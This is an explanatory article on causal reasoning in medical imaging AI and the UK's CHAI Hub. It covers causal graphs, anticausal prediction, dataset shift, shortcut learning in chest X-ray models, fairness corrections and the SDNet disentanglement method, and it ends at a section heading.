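# Causality in medical imaging AI: the research behind the CHAI Hub

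## The CHAI Hub and the causal ideas it starts from

The CHAI Hub (Causality in Healthcare AI) is a British research consortium that builds artificial intelligence for medicine on explicit assumptions about what causes what. The University of Edinburgh leads it, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body, funds it. The hub's director is Sotirios Tsaftaris, an Edinburgh professor of machine learning and computer vision. The hub lists five other member universities: Imperial College London, University College London, King's College London, Manchester and Exeter. The grant started on 1 February 2024 and runs until 31 January 2029, according to Imperial College London's project page, *CHAI*.

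Most medical AI learns associations. Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled scans, and the network picks up whatever patterns predict the labels, whether or not those patterns are related to the disease. It may then do worse at a hospital with different patients or a different scanner. The Hub's premise is that developers can do better if they write down the causal relationships behind their data and design their models accordingly. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Zhu, 2025) also attributes part of this problem to learning associations instead of mechanisms, but it warns of "causal-washing", in which methods are described in causal terms without rigorous evidence. That risk is a good reason to check what the causal part of any method adds.

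CHAI probably costs £12 million in total, with EPSRC paying about £9.6 million, although the University of Edinburgh describes the full £12 million as EPSRC money. The university's *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation* covers two hubs, CHAI and one on electronics, at £12 million each. *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*, from UKRI, the national agency that includes EPSRC, gives only a total of £80 million for nine hubs. The competition rules, in UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research*, capped a hub's full cost at £12 million and had EPSRC pay 80% of it. A share of £9.6 million also fits the £60 million that EPSRC had set aside for up to six such hubs.

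The CHAI Hub's poster *Revolutionising Healthcare AI* (2025) describes its four research themes, with examples. One is using causal ideas to improve ordinary machine learning, for instance by removing bias from data. Another is causal discovery, in which researchers try to learn from data which variables affect which, as in large networks of genes. The third is causal representation learning, which means extracting meaningful variables from raw data such as images. The last is decision support, where researchers combine clinical trials with routine records to suggest treatments.

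Five flagship projects, all at an early stage, appear in the CHAI Hub's *Research projects*:

- Problem fingerprinting aims at tools that model the cause-and-effect relationships in a dataset, so that users can see how real-world changes will shift it.
- The causal agent would give a large language model tools and memory for teaching, causal discovery and data analysis.
- Chronological causal discovery looks for causes in patient records that change over time.
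- Meta-risk assessment combines existing risk models, for heart disease among others, and will test the result on Scottish health data.
- Counterfactual stress testing, the flagship closest to imaging, checks medical AI against "what if" versions of its data.

Ben Glocker of Imperial, the Hub's knowledge transfer lead, ran a related pilot between September 2025 and February 2026. According to Imperial College London's *Model Stress Testing Using Causal Generative AI*, the pilot used artificial chest X-rays and mammograms to look for weaknesses in diagnostic models, with the aim of informing guidance from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. Outside the flagships, the nine smaller grants in the CHAI Hub's *funded projects* include studies of rugby league tackles, psychosis drugs and emergency care in Shropshire. Only one, on blood clots in the lungs, is about reading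 scans.

Much of the Hub's intellectual background comes from two groups that work on medical images, one at Imperial and one at Edinburgh. Imperial's *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) argued that researchers should draw the causal structure of a dataset before choosing how to learn from it. At Edinburgh, Tsaftaris has held a chair supported by Canon Medical and the Royal Academy of Engineering since 2019. Its aim, according to his research group's page (VIOS, *Canon Medical/Royal Academy of Engineering Research Chair in Healthcare AI*), is to learn causal representations from complex health records with little supervision. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) came out of that partnership, and three of its six authors worked at Canon Medical Research Europe. Both papers predate the grant.

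### Causal graphs and structural causal models

Sanchez and colleagues explain the basic ideas with three variables: a patient's age, whether the patient has Alzheimer's disease, and an MRI scan of the patient's brain. Alzheimer's goes along with a loss of grey matter. Ordinary ageing shrinks the brain too, and the disease generally appears late in life. Nothing that happens in a brain can change how many years its owner has lived. Put an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and the result is a causal graph:

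age → disease, age → scan, disease → scan

The arrows in such a graph never form a loop. Age is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables. A confounder makes the two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. If Alzheimer's had no effect on the brain, patients with the disease would still have smaller brains on average because they are older.

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and Castro and colleagues point out that it is a strong one, because it means claiming that there is no direct effect. The Alzheimer's graph also leaves out some variables, including genes and education. Sleep would be hard to include because bad sleep seems to worsen the disease and the disease worsens sleep, which would create a loop in the graph.

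A structural causal model, or SCM, adds an equation for each variable:

xₖ := fₖ(paₖ, nₖ)

Here paₖ stands for the direct causes of xₖ (its "parents" in the graph), nₖ is a noise term that covers everything the model leaves out, and fₖ is the function, or mechanism, that computes xₖ from the two. The sign := marks a one-way assignment. For the Alzheimer's example:

age := f₁(n₁)

disease := f₂(age, n₂)

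scan := f₃(age, disease, n₃)

If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint probability of the three variables splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(age, disease, scan) = P(age) × P(disease | age) × P(scan | age, disease)

So far this is ordinary probability. Any distribution over three variables factors this way, in any order, so no number of passively collected scans could show that these three arrows point the wrong way. The graph has to come from somewhere else. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) accordingly divides the field into causal inference, which starts from relationships that a researcher has specified, often from medical knowledge, and causal discovery, which tries to find those relationships in data. Discovery also needs assumptions, for example about the shape of the functions or the noise.

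What makes the model causal is its account of interventions. To intervene on a variable, written do(·), is to set it to a value from outside and so cut it off from its usual causes. In the equations, do(disease = d) deletes the line for disease and puts the constant d in its place. The other lines stay as they were, and the factor for disease drops out of the product:

P(age, scan | do(disease = d)) = P(age) × P(scan | age, d)

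Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose half of a population is young and half is old, and 10% of the young and 40% of the old have the disease. Suppose also that old age reduces brain volume by 10 units and the disease reduces it by another 10. Then 80% of the people with the disease are old, and their average loss is 18 units. Among people without it, 40% are old and the average loss is 4 units, so the gap between the groups is 14 units. If an experimenter could assign the disease at random, both groups would be half old and the gap would be 10 units, because the other 4 come from the difference in age between the original groups.

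### From prediction to treatment

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this formalism, sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what tends to occur together, such as how likely Alzheimer's is given a certain scan. Intervention concerns what would happen across a population if someone changed a variable. A causal counterfactual concerns one case, such as what a woman's scan would look like today if she had never developed the disease. Answering that with an SCM requires keeping her own noise terms, which carry everything individual about her that the other variables leave out, then changing her disease status and recomputing the scan. Nobody can check the answer directly, because she did develop the disease and only her actual scan can be observed.

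Image classifiers work at the level of association. They estimate P(disease | scan), and even a perfect estimate would not be enough to predict what a treatment would do. In the Alzheimer's graph, all the arrows at the scan point into it, so changing the scan would not change the disease. P(disease | do(scan = s)) therefore equals P(disease) for every s, although P(disease | scan = s) varies greatly with s. If a drug made brain tissue swell and did nothing else, the classifier's estimate of the probability of Alzheimer's would fall even though the patients were no better.

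A question about treatment needs a model that contains the treatment, T, and an outcome, Y, such as a later score on a memory test. Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the drug, and Y(0) is the same patient's outcome without it. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average over patients. Researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so they usually compare groups by computing E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]. This works in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the drug, but generally not in hospital records, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient is. Severity of illness also affects the outcome, which makes it a confounder.

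Records can still yield an answer under conditions that Sanchez and colleagues spell out. There must be no unmeasured confounders, every patient must have had some chance of getting each treatment, and "the treatment" must mean one definite thing. They mention a study that used existing data to imitate a trial and found signs that metformin, a diabetes drug, might prevent dementia. Such a study can't support a much stronger conclusion, because the records cannot show that every confounder was measured. Even a flawless trial gives only an average effect, and some patients respond far better than others. A doctor wants to know the effect on one particular patient, Y(1) − Y(0), which is a counterfactual.

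Confounding matters for diagnosis as well as for questions about treatment. Sanchez and colleagues report results for a standard neural network trained to recognise Alzheimer's in brain scans from ADNI, a large American research collection. Its precision, the share of its positive diagnoses that were right, was 87.7% for patients in their sixties, 91.4% for those in their seventies and 75.5% for those aged 80 to 90. About one positive diagnosis in four was therefore wrong in the oldest group, yet the network caught 97.1% of the true cases there, more than in either younger group. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the false alarms to healthy old brains that have shrunk with age and look diseased. That explanation is plausible and fits the high catch rate and many false alarms. However, precision also depends on how common the disease is in each age group, so the drop alone doesn't confirm it.

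### Causal and anticausal prediction

A classifier predicts a label from an image, but the image need not be the cause of the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. If X is the image and Y is the label, the causal case is X := n₁ and Y := f(X, n₂), and the anticausal case is Y := n₁ and X := f(Y, n₂).

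Castro and colleagues offer a simple test for telling which is which. If digitally editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label, then the image causes the label.

The same photographs of skin lesions can be used for a causal or an anticausal task, depending on how they were labelled. If the labels come from biopsies that confirmed or ruled out melanoma, predicting them from the photographs is anticausal, because the cancer shaped the lesion's appearance and retouching the photograph would not change the tissue. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" from looking at the photograph, the task is causal, because editing the photograph could well change the verdict.

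When radiologists outline brain tumours by hand on MRI scans, the image clearly causes the outline. If the visible edge of the tumour were different, the radiologist would draw a different line, but redrawing the line wouldn't change the scan. A model trained on these outlines learns to imitate the people who drew them, including any mistakes they make about where the tumour's edge is.

Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. If the radiologist wrote the report from the scan alone, the task is causal. But the radiologist may also have had blood tests or other results, and may have relied on them more than on the scan. Editing the image would then change some reports and not others. Where a blood test decided what the report said, the disease is a common cause of both image and report, and researchers often treat this much like the anticausal case. Deciding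 which description fits requires knowing how the hospital produced its reports.

The Alzheimer's example has the same difficulty. Sanchez and colleagues draw the arrow from disease to scan, which makes sense for the disease as a biological process. But they also note that a clinician makes the diagnosis using all available information, including images. The recorded diagnosis, which a classifier trains on, could therefore change if someone edited the scan. More generally, Sanchez and colleagues lean towards the view that most prediction from images is anticausal, but they acknowledge other influential work that treats prediction as causal, on the grounds that a model copies the human process of assigning labels.

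The direction matters in practice because of a further assumption, the independence of cause and mechanism, which says that how often a cause occurs carries no information about how it produces its effect. For instance, a radiologist's rule for referring patients doesn't depend on how common any particular scan is. A hospital may have a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, but the unlabelled images reveal only P(X), the distribution of images. In a causal task, P(X) is the distribution of the cause, so it carries no information about P(Y | X), which the model has to learn. In an anticausal task, the two may share information, so learning from unlabelled data is possible in principle, as *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) states more formally.

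Castro and colleagues conclude from this that unlabelled scans offer little hope of any fundamental gain in outlining tumours or organs. They add that unlabelled data can make an imperfect model more stable and may reduce the number of labels it needs. Every model trained on a few dozen outlines is imperfect, so it could benefit in these ways. The early evidence for the general principle was also fairly thin, because Schölkopf and colleagues ran no new experiments and reanalysed results from three earlier studies. Tsaftaris's group has published several methods that learn to outline anatomy or disease partly from unlabelled scans, which is the kind of task where the Imperial argument predicts the least benefit.

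## How dataset shift and shortcuts make models fail in new hospitals

Whether a task is causal or anticausal also affects what can go wrong when a model moves to a new hospital. Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. If the two could differ in any way, nothing learned from the training data would have to hold for the new data. Castro and colleagues therefore use causal graphs to work out which part of the process that generates the data has changed.

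To the image X and the label Y they add a third variable, Z, which is the patient's actual anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image is an imperfect measurement of it. In a causal task, such as copying hand-drawn tumour outlines, the joint distribution splits into

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | X)

In an anticausal task, such as predicting a biopsy result, it splits into

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z)

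The factor P(X | Z) appears in both, which leaves five different factors and so five kinds of shift:

- Population shift changes P(Z) in a causal task, for instance because the new hospital's patients are older. It needs no correction in principle, since P(Y | X) is the same in both places. But there is no guarantee for kinds of patient who were missing from the training data.
- Annotation shift changes P(Y | X) in a causal task. Senior radiologists may label the scans at one hospital and trainees at another, so that the same scan would get different labels. There is no general correction, and somebody may have to relabel the data.
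- Prevalence shift changes P(Y) in an anticausal task, because the disease is more common in one place than in the other. Developers can correct for it if they know the new prevalence.
- Manifestation shift changes P(Z | Y) in an anticausal task. The same disease affects the body differently in the two groups of patients, and correcting for that takes strong assumptions about what the difference is.
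- Acquisition shift changes P(X | Z) in either kind of task, usually because of a different scanner or different settings. Developers can reduce it by aligning the images and standardising their brightness, and some methods try to separate anatomy from scanner appearance.

Several kinds of dataset shift can happen at once. A research team might train a model on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients and then use it in ordinary clinics with weaker scanners and younger patients. This combines acquisition shift with population shift.

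Prevalence shift can make a model's positive results much less reliable, even if the model still tells ill patients from healthy ones just as well. For example, a classifier might have 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of patients who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic where half have the disease, it flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its positive results are correct. Among 1,000 patients at a general hospital where 5% have the disease, it flags 45 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 45 of its 140 positive results, or about 32%, are correct.

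Bayes' rule can correct the probabilities. A 90% chance of disease at the clinic is odds of 9 to 1. The odds before any scan were 1 to 1 at the clinic and are 1 to 19 at the hospital, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, which is 32% again. The hospital can then require stronger evidence before it acts on a scan. However, this works only if nothing but prevalence changed. If the general hospital also sees milder cases, the classifier will probably miss more of them, and the corrected figure will be wrong too.

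### Selection bias

Training data can also be misleading because of how patients are selected. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only when it looks suspicious, so a collection of biopsied lesions contains few ordinary moles. If selection depends only on the image, the probability of a label given an image, P(Y | X), stays the same. If selection depends only on the label, it causes a prevalence shift. Developers sometimes create this shift themselves by training on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients.

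The worst case is when two factors both affect whether a patient enters the dataset. Entry is then a common effect of the two, so they can correlate among the included patients even if they are unrelated in the population. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 have a pacemaker, 100 have pneumonia, and the two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. A hospital X-rays everyone who has at least one of them, which is 190 people. Of the 100 people with pacemakers, 10 have pneumonia, while all 90 people without pacemakers have it. A network trained on these X-rays would learn that a pacemaker is strong evidence against pneumonia, which is false in the population. Correcting this generally requires knowing, or assuming, how patients were selected.

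### Shortcut learning

A confounder can produce a misleading correlation as well. Sanchez and colleagues imagine a set of brain scans from two hospitals. One has a large neurological unit, so many of its patients have Alzheimer's disease, and it happens to use a powerful 3T MRI scanner. The other has no such unit, sees fewer Alzheimer's patients and uses a more common 1.5T scanner. The causal graph is

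hospital → disease, hospital → scanner, disease → scan, scanner → scan

The first arrow means only that the choice of hospital determines how common the disease is among the patients. Scanner type and disease are correlated because both depend on the hospital. The scanner may be easier for a network to recognise than the disease, and relying on it to predict the disease is called shortcut learning.

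A shortcut can score well without using any information about the brain. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans, and only the first uses a 3T scanner. Alzheimer's affects 800 patients at the first hospital and 100 at the second. A rule that labels every 3T scan as diseased and every other scan as healthy would be correct for 800 patients at the first hospital and 900 at the second, or 85% overall. It would score about the same on new scans from the same two hospitals. If the second hospital then switched to a 3T scanner, the rule would label all of its patients as diseased and be correct for only 10% of them, even though the patients were no different.

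Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found nearly this situation in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

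A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it recognised pneumonia about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The combined score was inflated because much of it came from telling the two hospitals apart. Scoring each hospital separately would have revealed this without images from a third.

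The same study includes an experiment that isolates the cause. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between them:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

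The network performed better on images from the hospitals it was trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. The decline in its performance in Indiana is less certain, because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there and the confidence intervals are wide. Still, these results are much better evidence for shortcut learning than the original comparison, in which the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how readily they labelled an image as pneumonia.

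Removing the shortcut by hand would have been hard. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Mount Sinai's emergency department and wards used machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it.

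Some shortcuts still work in new hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects tubes could do well at any hospital that treats its patients this way, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Good results at a new hospital therefore don't prove that a model has learned to recognize the disease.

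The COVID-19 pandemic produced many more examples. Vlontzos, Rueckert and Kainz (2022), in *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis*, cite a 2021 finding by DeGrave and colleagues that models meant to detect COVID-19 were picking up cues such as hospital identifiers. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found high accuracy on images from familiar sources and poor accuracy on others, which they attributed to differences such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position. Some datasets made shortcuts easy to learn. Many studies took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, according to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray* (2021). If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could score well by telling adults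 from children.

Performance can also drop for reasons other than shortcuts. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) describes a classifier whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of patients. Vaccination may have changed how the disease affects the lungs, which would be manifestation shift. Age, sex and severity were also possible explanations, and we can't tell from the overall drop which of these mattered.

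The drop in performance can be much smaller in more recent results. In *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026), a chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.831 when its training and test images came from the same collection, and 0.813 when it had trained on a different one. This comparison covers only one pair of datasets. The model is also an anomaly detector, which learns what normal images look like and flags those that differ. It may be less exposed to shortcuts because it doesn't learn from disease labels that could correlate with a scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews more than 82 studies that combine causal methods with transfer between datasets, still describes failure across hospitals and scanners as frequent.

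### Why every correction assumes a causal structure

Glocker's group at Imperial has extended this reasoning to differences between groups of patients, such as men and women. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) divide an image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the patient's group. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known. A disparity in prevalence, presentation or annotation can break this condition, and any of the three can be something a model should use or should ignore.

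A prevalence disparity means that a disease is more common in one group than in another. Alzheimer's is more common in older people, and a model should take that into account. A skin cancer dataset might show a similar gap between racial groups only because they have unequal access to dermatologists. A model that learned this gap would over- or underdiagnose some patients once access was equal. Hiding the group from the model would therefore help with the skin cancer dataset but do harm with the Alzheimer's dataset, even though the two could have identical statistics.

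A presentation disparity means that the same disease looks different in different groups. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a model can make good use of that difference. But if doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, the disease will look more advanced there, and a model may associate its appearance with peculiarities of the local scanners. Jones and colleagues doubt there is any general fix for this apart from collecting better data.

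Annotation disparities come from labelling groups by different standards. Doctors may consider age when deciding whether a patient has osteoporosis, and a model can safely copy them if the next hospital does the same. A more harmful disparity arises if a language model extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. An image classifier could then learn those mistakes by recognising the scanners used in Spanish-speaking areas. The best remedy may be to relabel everything consistently.

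Jones and colleagues conclude that every method for correcting bias assumes some causal structure, whether or not its developers draw one. This is hard to fault, because when two causal structures fit the same data but call for opposite corrections, choosing a correction means assuming one of them is right. To decide which links a model should keep, they suggest asking whether each would still exist in an unbiased hospital. This makes fairness a question about dataset shift, with the unbiased hospital as the new site.

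How much this matters in practice is less clear. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, examine a popular family of methods that remove information about a patient's group from a network's internal representation. They prove that if the test data has the same distribution as the training data, removing group information that ordinary training would have used also removes something useful for the prediction, because ordinary training would have used that information only if it helped. This explains why earlier comparisons on matched data found no consistent benefit.

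Jones and Glocker also ran tests on eleven combinations of a dataset and a patient characteristic. How easily a network could identify the characteristic varied greatly. It could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of up to 0.986, but from a photograph of the retina with only 0.642. When they mislabelled a quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy, accuracy suffered significantly only where the group was easy to identify from the images, since the network could then learn a separate, faulty rule for that group. Removing group information helped in those settings too, but did harm where the group was hard to identify. The benefit also varied with the causal type of bias, but Jones and Glocker call this only initial evidence, so their experiments provide stronger evidence about the effect of group visibility than about the effect of causal structure.

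### Objections to relying on causal structure

Data alone can't confirm a causal graph, so a developer who relies on one may be formalising a guess. Castro and colleagues accept that finding the right assumptions is the real challenge, but they argue that drawing a graph at least lets other researchers see the assumptions and dispute them. Data can also provide evidence against a graph. In the two-hospital example, the graph implies that scanner type and disease are unrelated among patients of the same hospital. If a hospital with both scanners sent its likely Alzheimer's patients to the better one, its records would show a link between scanner type and disease, which would mean the graph was missing an arrow.

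Drawing a causal graph helps, but the graph only covers variables that somebody thought to include. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with the colours inverted, and Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Drawing a graph beforehand would probably not have revealed it. A network also may not follow the causal structure that its designers assumed. According to Abdelsamea and colleagues, researchers have largely not verified whether the networks in this field recover causes or just stable correlations, partly because they mostly evaluate the networks by ordinary accuracy.

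Another objection is that causal features may not transfer any better. In theory, a model that uses only an outcome's direct causes should be robust, because the relationship between the outcome and all of those causes should stay the same wherever the mechanism does. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks using tables of data about health, employment, education and politics. For each task, they chose a set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a wider set that added features that arguably do. For diabetes, the first set included education and past smoking, and the second added obesity and diet.

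Allowing for error bars, models that used every available feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new settings. In seven tasks, the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Adding consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks where such features existed. Specialised causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the wider causal set. Nastl and Hardt think the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, so they don't take the results as refuting it. They also think supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods perform best.

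The CHAI Hub has published a reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025), with Tsaftaris among its authors. Machlanski and colleagues point out that many of the features labelled as causal had unstable relationships with the outcome, while many of the others were stable. In the income task, for example, place of birth and race were both unstable. Either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders, and either way the theory's conditions weren't met. That seems right, but Machlanski and colleagues also admit that researchers can rarely claim to have measured every cause, so the theory's guarantee will rarely apply.

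They also simulate a case where the causal model does better, using the formula y = ax + s(b·r) + noise. Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features does better if s stays at 1 in the test data, and the model with only x does better if s flips to −1. But the formula computes y from r as well as from x, so on an ordinary causal reading r is also a cause of y, with an effect that changes sign. The simulation therefore shows that stable features are valuable, but not that causal features are the stable ones.

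Both sides could agree that the size of the shift matters. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a benchmark is a useful test of causal methods only if its spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new setting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out more exactly when causal knowledge helps linear models. They suppose a developer has plenty of data from the old setting, n labelled cases from the new one, and k candidate models based on partial causal knowledge. The developer can reliably benefit from the best candidate if its error in the new setting is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(k)/n, but no algorithm can reliably do so if the difference is smaller. Large shifts tend to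 produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different and labelled cases from it are scarce.

Medical scans differ from these tables because, when a disease causes the appearance of a scan, a model restricted to causes of the disease couldn't use the scan at all. The choice is instead between using effects of the disease and using effects of the scanner or hospital, and it matters only if knowing the hospital helps predict the disease. When Zech and colleagues gave both training hospitals the same pneumonia rate, an ordinary network with access to the whole image did almost as well in Indiana as where it was trained.

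## Disentangled representations: separating anatomy from appearance

A disentangled representation stores different aspects of an image in separate parts. For a heart scan, one part might hold the shape of the heart and another the brightness and contrast produced by the scanner. If the separation were complete, a model that used only the part holding the shape would still work well under acquisition shift, such as a change of scanner.

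The field has no agreed definition of disentanglement, as Liu, Sanchez and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain*, a tutorial from Tsaftaris's group. Under one formal definition, a representation split into parts, Z = Z₁ × … × Zₙ, is disentangled if transforming one part changes one aspect of the image without affecting what the other parts control. For example, enlarging the heart in the anatomy part should not make the image brighter.

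Most methods look for factors that are statistically independent, but real factors often aren't. In a causal representation, the factors S₁, …, Sₙ follow a structural causal model, and a function G turns them into the image X:

Sᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, nᵢ), X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes independent factors as the special case in which the causal graph has no arrows. Age and Alzheimer's disease are correlated, so an encoder required to produce independent factors could not have a separate factor for each. A causal representation could include both factors and connect them with an arrow from age to disease.

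Anatomy and scanner can also be correlated, as at the two hospitals with different scanners, so independence does not hold in the kind of dataset that encourages shortcut learning.

### How SDNet works

Chartsias, Joyce and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled representation learning in cardiac image analysis*, introduced SDNet, the Edinburgh group's method for splitting a heart scan into anatomy and appearance. It consists of four networks:

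1. The anatomy encoder turns the scan into a stack of eight black-and-white maps, each the same size as the scan. Every pixel belongs to one map. One map may show the left ventricle and another the heart muscle, while the surrounding tissue is spread over the rest.
2. The appearance encoder takes the scan and the maps and produces a vector z of eight numbers. For each number it predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, then draws a value.
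3. A small segmentation network turns the maps into the final outlines.
4. The decoder rebuilds the scan from the maps and z. It uses z only to rescale and shift its own internal features, so that each feature F becomes γF + β. The values of γ and β are the same at every pixel, which means that z can make a type of tissue brighter but can't determine where the tissue is.

The maps have to be black and white for the separation to work. The anatomy encoder first gives each pixel eight values that add up to 1, and SDNet then rounds each value to 0 or 1. Without the rounding, the encoder could store the scan's brightness as shades of grey in the maps, and the decoder could rebuild the scan from them without using z. After rounding, a pixel's values can show little more than which of eight regions it belongs to, so information about brightness has to go into z.

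Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

L = 0.01 L_KL + 10 L_segm + 10 L_adv + L_rec + L_zrec

L_segm compares the predicted outlines with ones drawn by humans. L_adv rewards outlines that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. L_rec is the average difference between the scan and its reconstruction, and L_KL keeps z close to a standard Gaussian. For L_zrec, the decoder builds an image from a random z and the appearance encoder has to recover that z from the image, which makes the model less likely to ignore z. Only L_segm needs scans paired with human outlines, so the model can also learn from unlabelled scans.

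A trained SDNet can make an MR scan look like a CT scan. Its decoder combines the maps from the MR scan with z from a CT scan to produce an image with the MR patient's anatomy and CT-like brightness. Chartsias and colleagues support the quality of these conversions with only a few example images. They also trained a simple classifier to tell MR from CT using z alone, and it was right for 92% of images from six new subjects. This shows that z contains information about the type of scan, but it doesn't rule out that the maps do too.

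### Results on heart scans

The main experiment used ACDC, a public collection of heart MRI from 100 patients with outlines of both ventricles and the heart muscle. Chartsias and colleagues made 1,200 unlabelled images available for training in every run and varied the number of labelled ones. They scored the results by Dice overlap, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. They compared SDNet with a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, trained only on the labelled images. They also compared it with self-training, in which a network labels the unlabelled images and retrains on the result, and with a U-Net with the discriminator added, which amounts to SDNet without the reconstruction loss.

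| Share of labels used | U-Net | Self-training | SDNet without reconstruction | SDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 75% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| 6% | 65% | 47% | 75% | 78% |
| 3% | 52% | 24% | 75% | 77% |
| 1.5% (one patient) | 21% | 16% | 67% | 73% |

With labels from only one or two patients, SDNet did far better than the U-Net and self-training, which both scored below 55%. The U-Net's 21% can't be a simple average, because it scored between 26% and 35% on each of the three structures, but these scores are poor too. Most of the improvement came from the discriminator, which scores the shape of outlines and doesn't separate anatomy from appearance. The reconstruction loss, which makes SDNet separate the two, added six points with one labelled patient and two or three points with slightly more. These gains were statistically significant.

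SDNet may also have used more labels than reported. Its discriminator needs real outlines to learn from, and Chartsias and colleagues took these from the dataset's pairs of images and outlines. They don't make clear whether those pairs came only from the one labelled patient. If some came from other patients, the 1.5% figure is too low.

On a smaller Edinburgh dataset of 26 healthy volunteers, again with one person labelled, SDNet scored 79% and the version without reconstruction 75%. The difference wasn't significant, but each test set had only four people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

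SDNet can also learn from MR and CT together. With CT scans from only one subject, it had a Dice score of 23% on CT, and adding the full set of labelled MR scans raised this to 56%. We can't tell how much of this gain depends on disentanglement without a comparison to an ordinary network trained on the same mixture.

Wech, Schad and colleagues later extended SDNet to fast heart scans that don't require patients to hold their breath (*Joint image reconstruction and segmentation of real-time cardiac MRI in free-breathing*, 2024). In five patients with an irregular heartbeat, two expert readers rated these images higher than standard ones. This suggests the design is useful in practice, but the study was small and did not test whether disentanglement was the reason for the higher ratings.

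### Should unlabelled scans help at all?

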